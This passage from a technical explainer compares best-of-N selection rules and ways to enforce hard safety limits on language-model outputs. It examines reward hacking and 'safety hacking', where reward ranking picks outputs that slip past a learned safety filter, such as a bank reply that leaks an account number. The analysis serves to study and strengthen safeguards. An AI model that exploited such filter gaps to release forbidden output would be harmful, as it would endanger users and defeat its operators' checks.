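Huang and colleagues take a more cautious approach, called pessimism, in which they assume that scores may be wrong where the reward model has little evidence. Their rule limits how much selection can favour rare outputs by maximising average proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is half the amount by which the selected policy's coverage coefficient exceeds one.

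The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the cutoff $\lambda$ at which the weights $w_i=\max\{0,(\hat r(x,y_i)-\lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1.
3. Draw candidates again, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and release the first one accepted.

The third step is rejection sampling. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the first batch to save computation and used best-of-N instead if the rule accepted nothing.

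For the bank's pool with $\beta=0.1$, the cutoff is 0.61. C exceeds it by 0.29, B by 0.10 and A by 0.01, so their selection probabilities are 72.5%, 25% and 2.5%. D falls below the cutoff, so this rule never selects it, whereas a softmax gives every candidate some chance.

The weights grow linearly rather than exponentially, which also keeps the computation manageable. If scores range from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the rule needs on the order of 10 candidates, ignoring logarithmic factors, while exact rejection sampling for the softmax distribution could need on the order of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

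For a fixed $\beta$, the rule has a guaranteed minimum performance for any number of candidates N. Performance can still fall as N grows if it starts above that minimum.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the generator and up to 8,192 candidates. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single output.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimistic rule |
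|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The rule stopped the weakest reward model from making results worse, but the gain of 0.9 is within the margin of error. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N did as well or slightly better. Across these tests and eight others on MMLU and MATH, the pessimistic rule had the higher average in eight of twelve comparisons, though many of the differences weren't statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because it uses the best $\beta$ for that rule and an untuned N for best-of-N.

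### Is best-of-N suboptimal?

Huang and colleagues say yes, on theoretical grounds. They measure a reward model's error, $\varepsilon^2$, as the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward over the generator's outputs. They measure success by average true reward, compared with a desired policy whose coverage coefficient is $C$. For any selection rule, they prove that there are cases in which the shortfall is at least

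$$\frac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The bound applies for $C$ of 16 or more and comes from the worst-case placement of scoring errors. If the desired outputs make up 5% of what the generator writes, $C$ is 20. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and all of the squared error falls on those outputs, their scores are off by $0.1\times\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.45. No rule can correct this from the scores alone, and the bound puts the unavoidable loss at 0.11.

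This limit applies to every rule, but a second result counts against best-of-N in particular. Best-of-N can make an output up to N times more likely, so it can concentrate on the fraction 1/N of outputs with the largest errors. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss is at least proportional to $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, ignoring logarithms, so quadrupling N doubles this lower bound. A small N avoids this problem but may miss the good outputs.

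Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N can lose an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the pessimistic rule with the right $\beta$ loses at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ fell by a factor of 1,000, the bound on the pessimistic rule's loss would also fall by a factor of 1,000, but the bound for best-of-N would fall by a factor of only 100.

Sriraman and Block (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They define error and success differently from the earlier paper, which Block also co-wrote, but don't identify a mistake in it.

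The new measure of error, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, is how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two random outputs is better. If only one of the two rewards gives a tie, that counts as half a disagreement. The measure of success is the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the selected output beats a random output from the generator, regardless of the margin.

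Sriraman and Block also replace the coverage coefficient with $\mathcal E_M$, the part of the desired policy's probability that exceeds M times the generator's. If the desired policy chooses evenly from the best 5% of outputs, $\mathcal E_{20}=0$ and $\mathcal E_{10}=0.5$, because a rule that can raise probabilities only tenfold can cover only half of the desired policy. They prove that any rule can lose at least an amount proportional to

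$$\min_M\big\{M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\mathcal E_M\big\}$$

Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor. In the earlier paper, best-of-N performs poorly in cases involving rare outputs with large differences in true reward, but these outputs have little effect on a win rate.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reward model | Mean squared error of the scores | Share of pairs in the wrong order |
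| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate against the generator |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Can be suboptimal | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with a very large N | Can get worse | Can get worse |
| Proposed remedy | Chi-squared pessimism | Random choice among the top scores |

When every answer is simply right or wrong, both papers find best-of-N nearly optimal with a well-tuned N. In that case, average true reward and win rate measure essentially the same thing. Huang and colleagues' GSM8K experiment uses right-or-wrong answers, so it couldn't have shown the advantage that their theory predicts for other tasks.

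In Sriraman and Block's remedy, the system draws N candidates, keeps the highest-scoring fraction $1/M$, and releases one of those at random. With $M=2$, the bank would choose between C and B with equal probability. With $M=10$ and a pool of 1,000, the system would pick one of the top 100. Adding candidates makes the cutoff more accurate but never raises an output's probability by more than about a factor of M. The loss is therefore guaranteed to be at most proportional to $\mathcal E_M+M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+1/N$, which doesn't grow with N.

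Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared rule can have a win-rate loss many times larger than the new rule's, even with its best $\beta$. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the new rule on a language model. Because the new rule also has a setting to tune, they expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when an operator doesn't need performance to hold up as the pool grows.

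I think there is little practical reason to avoid a well-tuned best-of-N in most applications. A cap on selection is more useful when N varies with the available computing power, or when nobody has checked at what N quality starts to decline.

Neither theory gives much assurance about an ordinary reward model. If the model gets a quarter of the pairs wrong, $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ reaches 1 at $M=4$, so the guarantee allows a loss as large as the whole range of the win rate. Win rate is also a poor measure when some mistakes are far worse than others, because a reply that discloses an account number loses one comparison, just like a reply that is slightly too curt.

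### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

The chi-squared rule limits the selection of all rare outputs, whether or not their scores are wrong. A more targeted rule would reduce only the scores that are likely to be unreliable, which requires estimating each score's uncertainty.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate it with a second network, the predictor. The method has four steps:

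1. Generate ordinary answers to a set of training prompts. They need no labels.
2. Run the answers through the reward model and record its internal features, the numbers in one of its middle layers.
3. Train the predictor to reproduce those features.
4. For each new candidate, subtract a multiple of the predictor's squared error from the proxy reward, and pick the highest result.

The predictor should do well on familiar kinds of answers and badly on strange ones, so a large error suggests that the answer is also unlike those the reward model was trained on. The rule adds about as much computation per candidate as scoring it once. Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, this rule beats best-of-N by a margin that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$.

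They trained the predictor on GSM8K prompts and tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. The generator was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and OASST was again the main reward model. The table shows accuracy at the best N and at 512 candidates.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
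| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues report an improvement of 15.5% on GSM8K, but this compares the new rule's best result with best-of-N's at 512 candidates. The new rule's accuracy is 9.6 percentage points higher when both rules use 512 candidates, and 3.3 points higher when each uses its best pool size.

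Most surprisingly, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer (bottom row) worked better on both harder benchmarks and nearly as well on GSM8K. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from preferring typical answers rather than from correcting the reward model. Some of the benefit may also come from formatting. In an example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, but that answer also broke the instruction on how to present the final number.

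The penalty's weight needed only rough tuning. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 candidates was 80–81% with a penalty weight of 60–80% in the combined score, and 72.5% with a weight of 20%. The choice of features mattered more. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor to match a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 75%. Predictors that reproduced the features more accurately tended to select worse answers, apparently because they had learned to reproduce strange features too.

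The rule assumes that unfamiliar answers are more likely to be overrated. It can therefore reject an unusual but excellent answer, and it doesn't protect against common mistakes. For example, if the bank's generator often quotes account numbers, reply C will look familiar.

### Typical responses and ensembles

An earlier rule by Jinnai and colleagues, from 2024, measures familiarity within the pool itself. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the method uses a Wasserstein distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each response. For a single candidate, this distance is just its average distance from the responses in the pool. The rule can be written as

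$$y^*=\arg\max_{y_i}\left\{\hat r(x,y_i)-\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}d(y_i,y_j)\right\}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two responses and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. It favours high-scoring answers that resemble the others, so it assumes that the generator's typical answers are reasonably good. It needs no extra training, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of N. A pool of 512 has about 131,000 pairs, which is why Yu and colleagues consider the method impractical even for moderate pools.

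Researchers were already studying reward-model ensembles in 2023. The operator trains several reward models and picks the answer with the highest average score or, more cautiously, the highest minimum score. The idea is that an answer that exploits a flaw in one model is unlikely to score well on all of them.

Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles help reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded later that year that they mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. A simple calculation explains why averaging has a limit. If each of $k$ models has error variance $\sigma^2$, and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

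$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance by 40%, and adding more models can't reduce it by more than half. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors. If the bank's annotators all overlooked account numbers in otherwise helpful replies, every model in the ensemble could overrate C, and C might rank first even if each candidate is judged by its lowest score.

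### What tuning requires

All of these rules have at least one setting that determines how far to trust the scores, and the operator can't find the right value from the scores alone. Finding it requires some access to true reward, at least for a sample of outputs. For example, Huang and colleagues' formula for the best $\beta$ uses the reward model's squared error and the coverage coefficient, neither of which an operator normally knows.

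Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating the rule once, using as judge either a language model or a reward model that needs too much compute to run on every candidate. This is reasonable, but it tunes the rule to the judge's scores, including any errors the judge shares with the reward model that scores every candidate. People can grade the calibration sample instead, but this costs more.

The sample must include enough high-scoring outputs. In the earlier hypothetical example, true reward starts to fall at about the 96th percentile, so a random sample of 200 outputs would contain only about eight above that point. It is more efficient to grade extra outputs from the top of the ranking and reweight them when calculating averages.

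The next table applies the main rules to that example, using percentiles as scores. The last three rows assume a very large pool.

| Rule | Best setting | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | One candidate | 0.50 |
| Best-of-N, untuned | 1,000 candidates | 0.54 |
| Best-of-N, tuned | 15 candidates | 0.87 |
| Best-of-Poisson | About 16 candidates on average | 0.87 |
| Soft best-of-N | $\tau\approx 0.06$ | 0.87 |
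| Chi-squared pessimism | $\beta\approx 0.013$ | 0.89 |
| Random choice among the top scores | Top 10% | 0.90 |

Tuning N raises true reward from 0.54 to 0.87, and changing the rule adds at most another 0.03. The last two rules do slightly better here because they put less weight on the highest scores, where this reward model fails. The rules could rank differently with a reward model that makes different errors.

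Tuning for average true reward also does little to prevent rare violations. If one selected reply in 10,000 discloses an account number, a sample of 1,000 graded replies has a 90% chance of containing no disclosures. The operator could then choose the setting with the best average without learning how often it breaks the rule.

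## Adding a hard safety limit to the selection

A selection rule tuned for average quality can still release a forbidden output, so the operator has to set the safety limit separately. Papers use "constraint" for at least three different limits. Let $V(x,y)$ be 1 if output $y$ breaks the safety rule on prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise.

- An every-output limit requires $V(x,y)=0$ for every output the system releases.
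- A per-prompt limit requires $P(V=1\mid x)\le\delta$ for every prompt $x$.
- An average limit requires $P(V=1)\le\delta$ over all prompts taken together.

A system that meets the every-output limit also meets the other two, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose the bank accepts an average limit of 1%. The system could meet that limit by disclosing an account number in 1% of its replies to every question, or by disclosing one every time on one question in a hundred and never on the rest. In the second case, customers who ask that one question will always trigger a disclosure, and anyone else who discovers the question can do the same.

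A per-prompt limit of 1% rules this out, but someone who asks the same question 100 times can still have a 63% chance of getting at least one disclosure, so only the every-output limit matches the bank's ban.

Many methods limit the average of a learned cost instead of the rate of violations. The cost comes from a cost model, a network trained to score how harmful an output is. If safe outputs can have negative costs, they can offset violations in the average. Nine outputs with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 have an average of −0.4, which meets a limit of zero.

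### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest way to bring safety into best-of-N is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward score:

$$y^*=\arg\max_{y_i}\big\{\hat r(x,y_i)-\lambda\,\hat c(x,y_i)\big\}$$

An extra penalty of just over 0.19 would rank reply C, which quotes the account number, below B, but another pool could need a larger penalty. If reward scores always lie between 0 and 1, an extra penalty above 1 ranks every violating reply below every compliant one.

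If scores have no upper bound, no finite penalty can guarantee that the winner complies. Suppose a pool has one compliant and one violating reply, and both scores come from a standard normal distribution. The violating reply still wins 1.7% of the time with a penalty of 3 and 0.02% of the time with a penalty of 5. With power-law scores, the top scores in a large pool are so far apart that a fixed penalty rarely changes which reply wins. As the pool grows, the winner's chance of violating the rule approaches the share of violating replies in the generator's output.

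A penalty also can't help when every candidate breaks the rule, because the argmax still returns one of them.

The form of the penalty also matters. In the next table, the bank's replies have hypothetical costs between 0 and 1, and a weight of 2 is applied first to the whole cost and then only to the part above 0.5.

| Candidate | Reward | Cost | Penalty on whole cost | Penalty above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
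| A: lists common reasons | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| B: explains this failure | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| C: quotes the account number | 0.90 | 0.95 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| D: refuses to discuss it | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Both penalties stop the bank from sending C. But a penalty on the whole cost also favors lower-cost replies among those already within the limit, so the bank sends the useless refusal. If the penalty applies only to cost above the limit, the bank sends B.

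### A fixed penalty above a limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use this second kind of penalty, both to train a generator and to select from its outputs. With a cost limit $d$, the selection score is

$$\hat r(x,y_i)-\lambda\max\{0,\ \hat c(x,y_i)-d\}$$

Under their guarantee for best-of-N, if at least one candidate has a cost within the limit $d$, the selected output has a cost of at most $d+\epsilon$, provided that the penalty weight $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. A candidate that exceeds the limit by more than $\epsilon$ has a penalty greater than $R_{\max}$, so its total score is negative. A candidate within the limit has no penalty, so it scores higher as long as rewards are never negative. If rewards can go as low as $-R_{\max}$, $\lambda$ has to be twice as large.

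"Certifiable" needs qualifying because the guarantee concerns the learned cost and lapses if no candidate is within the limit. The guarantee also depends on $\lambda$, which Pandit and colleagues chose by experiment without using $R_{\max}$. In one training run they set it to 30. Their costs run from 0 to 1, with the limit at 0.5. If rewards could reach 15, this setting would guarantee nothing, because the permitted excess $\epsilon$ would be 0.5 and even the maximum cost would be allowed.

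With such a large weight, every response in that run fell below the cost limit, but many became much less helpful. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a generator's rules, stayed above the limit.

The guarantee for training is weaker than the one for selection. Training bounds only the expected cost, and Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". Selection comes closer to limiting the cost of every output, but it limits only the learned cost.

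They tested selection on 80 prompts, with 10 candidates for each. A human expert judged 76 of the selected responses safe, and 73 both safe and helpful. For a generator trained with Safe-RLHF, an earlier method that also uses separate reward and cost models, the figures were 49 and 44. The two sets of candidates came from different generators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

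Four of the 80 selected responses were unsafe. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 12%. Some of the four may have come from pools with no safe candidate, and others from cost model errors.

In a larger test, Pandit and colleagues' cost model accepted 898 of their generator's responses to 1,000 prompts, and human experts judged 56 of the accepted responses unsafe. So about 6% of the responses whose learned cost was within the limit still broke the constraint as people understood it.

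### What the cost model learns from

A limit on cost needs a scale with a fixed zero point, which comparisons alone can't provide. Safe-RLHF therefore trains its cost model on both comparisons and safe/unsafe labels. Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, since $k$ responses to a prompt provide only $k$ labels but $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons. A safe response that is slightly worse than other safe responses can then be scored as unsafe.

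This happens in the paper's worked example with five responses. The example exaggerates the effect by assigning all ten comparisons to the same two responses, but the problem still matters. The paper's own cost model learns only from labels.

They trained their cost model on Safe-RLHF's data and compared it with Safe-RLHF's own cost model on 1,000 labelled responses. Safe-RLHF's model rejected all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new model rejected only 22 safe responses but passed 8 unsafe ones. The new model is clearly better for most uses, but the choice is less obvious for a hard safety constraint, because Safe-RLHF's model passed no unsafe responses on this test.

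Another experiment separated the effects of the cost model and the training penalty. With Safe-RLHF's versions of both, people judged 64.0% of responses safe. Changing only the penalty raised this to 70.3%, changing only the cost model to 75.3%, and changing both to 93.6%. The test prompts came from the researchers' own dataset, which they designed to expose the older cost model's weaknesses, so the gains may be smaller on other prompts.

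### A penalty calibrated to an average

Instead of choosing $\lambda$ by trial and error, an operator can derive it from a limit on average cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call their method LARA. It starts from the usual RLHF objective, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and adds the condition that average cost must not exceed $\tau$. The weight $\lambda$ is then a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on harm. The calibration works as follows:

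1. Draw several outputs for each of a small set of prompts, and record their rewards and costs.
2. For a trial value of $\lambda$, weight each output in proportion to $\exp\big((\hat r-\lambda\hat c)/\beta\big)$ and compute the average cost over all prompts.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the average is above $\tau$, and lower it if the average is below.
4. When the two agree, use $\hat r-\lambda\hat c$ as the score for best-of-N.

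The search is quick because average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases.

For the bank's four replies, suppose C has a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of 0. With $\beta=0.1$ and a limit of 1%, the calibrated weight is 0.61. A softmax over the penalised scores then picks C 1% of the time, but best-of-N never picks C at this or any other weight above 0.19. On another prompt, where the violating reply's reward is 0.7 higher than that of the best safe reply, best-of-N with the same weight would pick the violating reply every time.

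The calibration is exact only for the softmax distribution used in the second step, although Chittepu and colleagues describe it as exact for methods such as best-of-N. Best-of-N could have a higher or lower average cost.

The approximation worked well in their experiments with two 3-billion-parameter generators, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, on prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of safety comparisons. With weights smaller than the calibrated one, the average cost of best-of-N exceeded the limit. Larger weights met the limit but produced less helpful responses.

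They then scored responses to 1,024 test prompts with separate reward and cost models. For Llama, the calibrated weight of 0.6 gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't retrain the generator. Safe-RLHF, which retrains it, did better.

The result was much weaker with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Its ratings of best-of-N were nearly the same with no penalty, the calibrated penalty and a penalty weight of 2. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that this judge does not clearly separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. Another possible explanation is that the penalty lowered the learned cost without making the responses much safer. A human evaluation would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

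A theorem bounds the error in the estimated weight, and the bound shrinks as the calibration set grows, but it is far too loose to use. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, weights up to 2 and $\beta=1$, bringing just one term of the bound down to 0.1 would take more than 600 billion outputs per prompt. Chittepu and colleagues warn that calibration may suffer if the prompts differ from those in real use. They suggest repeating the calibration on resampled prompts and choosing one of the higher resulting weights.

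LARA addresses only the average limit, which its paper calls a soft constraint. The paper reports training the cost model with the standard Bradley-Terry objective, so even a limit on the average has no absolute meaning unless something else in the training fixes the zero point.

### Filtering before ranking

A safety filter removes candidates instead of lowering their scores. The system draws N candidates, discards those that fail the filter, and returns the highest-scoring one that remains. If none remains, it abstains by returning nothing or sending a fixed fallback such as "Please call us about this transfer." The fallback must also meet the constraint on every prompt, which is easy to check when it is always the same sentence.

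If the filter never passes an unsafe candidate, every output meets the safety limit, regardless of the pool's size or how badly the reward model ranks. Filters do make mistakes, and selection can make those mistakes more frequent. But a filter rejects any candidate in which it detects a violation, whereas under a penalty a very high reward score can outweigh the violation.

The order of the two steps matters because if the bank ranked first and checked only the winner, it would reject C and abstain, although B was available. The bank can save computation by checking candidates from the highest score down and stopping at the first that passes, which gives the same result as filtering the whole pool.

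The drawback of a strict filter is that the system abstains whenever all N candidates fail. With a pass rate of 2% and 100 independent candidates, the chance of that is $0.98^{100}$, or 13%. In another 27% of cases exactly one candidate passes, so the reward scores don't affect the selection. On average only two candidates pass, so generating 100 candidates gives about as much selection as best-of-2. Cutting abstentions to 1% would take 228 candidates.

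The pass rate here is for a single prompt, not an average over prompts. If no candidate for a prompt ever passes the filter, the system always abstains, however many candidates it draws. Abstaining is right if the prompt asks for something forbidden, but not if the filter is rejecting good answers.

A cautious filter can easily reject every candidate. Safe-RLHF's cost model accepted only 44 of the 466 safe responses in Pandit and colleagues' test, or 9.4%. If each candidate passed independently at that rate, a system with ten candidates per prompt would abstain 37% of the time.

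### A mixture with a safe fallback

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh argue that a filter wastes information, because it treats a candidate just below the cutoff the same as a completely harmless one. Their method, Safety Game, instead gives each candidate a probability $\pi_i$ and releases one at random. It measures every candidate against a safe fallback. If $M_i$ is a candidate's gain in helpfulness over the fallback and $\Delta_i$ is its extra risk, the system solves

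$$\max_{\pi}\sum_i \pi_i M_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \pi_i\Delta_i\le T$$

This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly for each prompt. The cap $T$ applies to the mixture as a whole, so a risky candidate can be included if safer ones offset its risk. There is always a solution because the fallback has no extra risk.

That balancing is a serious drawback for a hard safety constraint. In the bank example, suppose the risks are the costs from the earlier table, the fallback is the refusal D and the cap is 0.35. B's extra risk is 0.29, so the bank could always send B. But the program uses the remaining risk to send C some of the time, because C has a higher reward. It sends B 91% of the time and discloses the account number to about one customer in eleven. A filter with the same cutoff would always send B.

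Nguyen and Tran-Thanh note that an operator who needs repeatable outputs can release the candidate with the highest probability instead of drawing one at random. That would fix this example but could exceed the cap in others. Suppose the cap is 0.10 and the only alternative to the fallback has an extra risk of 0.15. The program gives that candidate a probability of two thirds, so the operator would always release it, raising the extra risk to 0.15.

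The method sets a limit for each prompt, but what it limits depends on how risk is scored. In one version, the system asks the generator itself whether each candidate is potentially harmful and uses the logarithm of the probability that it answers yes. The average of these logarithms can be low even when the risk is high. Suppose the probabilities are 1% for the fallback, 0.1% for one candidate and 90% for another. A mixture that releases the 90% candidate a third of the time and the 0.1% candidate otherwise has a lower average log-risk than the fallback. It therefore meets a cap of zero, even though its chance of releasing a harmful output is about 30%.

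A theorem shows that if every risk score is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, lowering the cap by $2\varepsilon$ ensures that the mixture meets the original cap. The factor is two because the fallback's score may also be wrong. If the original cap is 0.10, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 lowers it to zero. If the scorer confidently misses a violation, the error is close to 1 on a probability scale, and the theorem offers no useful protection.

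The main experiment used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 responses that people had labelled for harmful compliance. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh took risk scores from Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, and tested a method that removed responses with risk scores above a cutoff, then picked the most helpful one left. They tried many cutoffs. With the best one, this method selected a safe response for 338 requests, while Safety Game selected one for 419 using the same scores.

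They attribute the difference to candidates that the classifier was unsure about but people considered safe. This is good evidence that graded risk scores contain useful information. But the count of 338 doesn't separate requests where the filter chose a harmful response from requests where no candidate passed, and that distinction is crucial for a hard constraint. Safety Game still failed to select a safe response for 21 requests.

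Results were less consistent when the generators scored their own candidates. The rate of harmful compliance ranged from 5% with LLaMA-2-7B to 42% with Llama-3.2-1B. Safety Game had the lowest rate of seven methods on three of the five generators, but the highest on Llama-3.2-1B. The other six methods are weak baselines for safety because they rank candidates by likelihood or judged correctness, not by risk. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute the poor result on Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest generator, to its poorly calibrated scores and report that a stronger external scorer fixed the problem.

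### A safety budget during generation

The methods so far wait for complete outputs. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply the limit while the generator is still writing. Their system, InferenceGuard, gives each response a safety budget $d$ and subtracts the cost of every new piece of text. Leaving out a discount factor, the remaining budget is

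$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\hat c_t,\qquad z_0=d$$

Costs can't be negative, so the remaining budget never increases. With a budget of 10, costs of 2, 3 and 6 leave 8, then 5, then −1, and the response fails at the third piece. To enforce the bank's ban, the cost model would have to give a single disclosure a cost that uses up the whole budget.

The search proceeds in blocks of 32 tokens:

1. Generate many continuations of the text so far.
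2. Give a large penalty to any that has used up its budget, or that a small network called a critic predicts will do so.
3. Keep the best quarter and continue from them.
4. If every continuation fails, try again while avoiding the tokens in the failed attempts.

If an account number appears halfway through a reply, the system can drop the last block and keep the acceptable text before it, which can save a lot of work. But the number of retries is limited, and when they run out, the search continues with the best text it has, even if all of it is over budget. The published algorithm always returns a response.

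In mathematics, "almost surely" means with probability one, although Ji and colleagues describe it as "a probability approaching one". In their theorem, any response that exhausts its budget has an infinite cost. If the best possible policy has a finite average cost, its probability of producing such a response must be zero, because any chance of an infinite cost would make the average infinite.

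That reasoning is correct and applies to a limit that every output must meet, but it assumes that a policy with a finite cost exists and that the system has found the best one. InferenceGuard uses a finite penalty, an imperfect critic and a limited search, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its outputs stay within budget.

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, with a budget of 10. It kept 91.04% of responses within budget with Alpaca-7B, a generator without safety training, and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training.

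Ji and colleagues also tested versions of best-of-N and other methods that subtracted a penalty with a fixed weight of 5. Some had reasonable average costs, but none kept every response within budget, and they were often too cautious when the responses were already safe. This is direct evidence that a method can have a good average and still produce individual violations, though a calibrated weight might have done better than the fixed one.

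Both success rates are based on the learned cost model rather than on human judgments of safety. The same model helped to train the critic, guided the search and determined which responses counted as safe. If it assigned a low cost to a response that disclosed an account number, InferenceGuard could output that response, and the evaluation would count it as safe.

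## How selection amplifies the errors of a learned safety filter

Suppose the bank installs a learned safety filter that catches 95% of replies containing an account number. The replies it misses might spell the number out in words or split it across two sentences. Each miss is a false pass, an unsafe candidate that the filter accepts. The system then ranks false passes and safe replies by reward alone, and a reward model that gives higher scores to specific answers may well rank a false pass first.

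In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse this failure in systems that filter candidates and then rank those that pass. They call it safety hacking, which occurs when the system returns an output that passes the learned filter but breaks the true safety rule, so abstaining doesn't count.

The failure can be divided into two stages. The first is contamination, in which the filter wrongly accepts unsafe candidates. How often this happens depends on the generator and the filter. The second is amplification, in which the reward ranking selects these false passes more often than a random choice among the accepted candidates would. The size of this effect depends on the reward model and the number of candidates.

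### From a rare false pass to a likely one

Let $e$ be the probability that a single draw is a false pass. If 2% of the generator's replies disclose an account number and the filter misses 5% of those, then $e = 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001$.

In the simplest case, every false pass outscores every safe candidate, so the system returns an unsafe reply whenever the pool contains at least one false pass. The at-least-one formula for good candidates therefore also gives the chance of an unsafe selection:

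$$1-(1-e)^N$$

| Candidates (N) | $e = 0.001$ | $e = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 256 | 23% | 92% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |

With one candidate, the bank's filter cuts the risk of a disclosure from 2% to 0.1%, a factor of 20. With 256 candidates, the risk would be 99.4% without the filter and 23% with it, a factor of about four. To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 with 256 candidates, the bank would need fewer than one false pass in about 2.5 million draws, so its filter could miss only about one disclosure in 50,000.

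Catching 95% of violations is also a generous assumption for many kinds of harm. *RealGuard* (2026) introduces a newer family of filters, and the largest has an F1 score of 81% for recognising harmful responses. F1 combines missed harms and false alarms in one measure.

Good average accuracy doesn't rule out this failure. Wachi and colleagues construct an example with two possible outputs, one safe and one unsafe, where the generator writes the unsafe one with probability $e$. The filter accepts outputs with a safety score of at least $b$ and gives the unsafe output exactly $b$. The reward model scores the unsafe output too high by a small amount $\xi$. The root-mean-square errors of the filter and the reward model are $b\sqrt e$ and $\xi\sqrt e$.

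With $b = 0.95$ and $e = 0.001$, the filter's error is only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making $e$ smaller brings both errors closer to zero, but the output selected from a pool of $1/e$ candidates still has about a 63% chance of being unsafe. The size of $\xi$ doesn't matter, because even the smallest lead is enough to put the wrong output first.

### Which group has the heavier upper tail

Real reward scores overlap, so some safe candidates will outscore some false passes. To cover this case, let $A$ be the set of safe outputs that the filter accepts and $B$ the set of false passes. For any score $t$, define the probabilities that a single draw falls in each set and scores above $t$:

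$$\Psi_A(t)=P(y\in A,\ \hat r(x,y)>t),\qquad \Psi_B(t)=P(y\in B,\ \hat r(x,y)>t)$$

The system must return a false pass if at least one false pass scores above $t$ and no safe accepted candidate does. The probability that no safe accepted candidate scores above $t$ is $(1-\Psi_A(t))^N$. Subtracting the cases where no false pass does either gives a lower bound on the chance of safety hacking:

$$(1-\Psi_A(t))^N-(1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t))^N$$

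The upper bound uses the opposite event. If a safe accepted candidate scores above some level $s$ and no false pass does, the system can't return a false pass. The chance of safety hacking is therefore at most

$$1-(1-\Psi_B(s))^N+(1-\Psi_A(s)-\Psi_B(s))^N$$

Both bounds hold at any score level, so the best estimate uses the $t$ that maximizes the lower bound and the $s$ that minimizes the upper bound.

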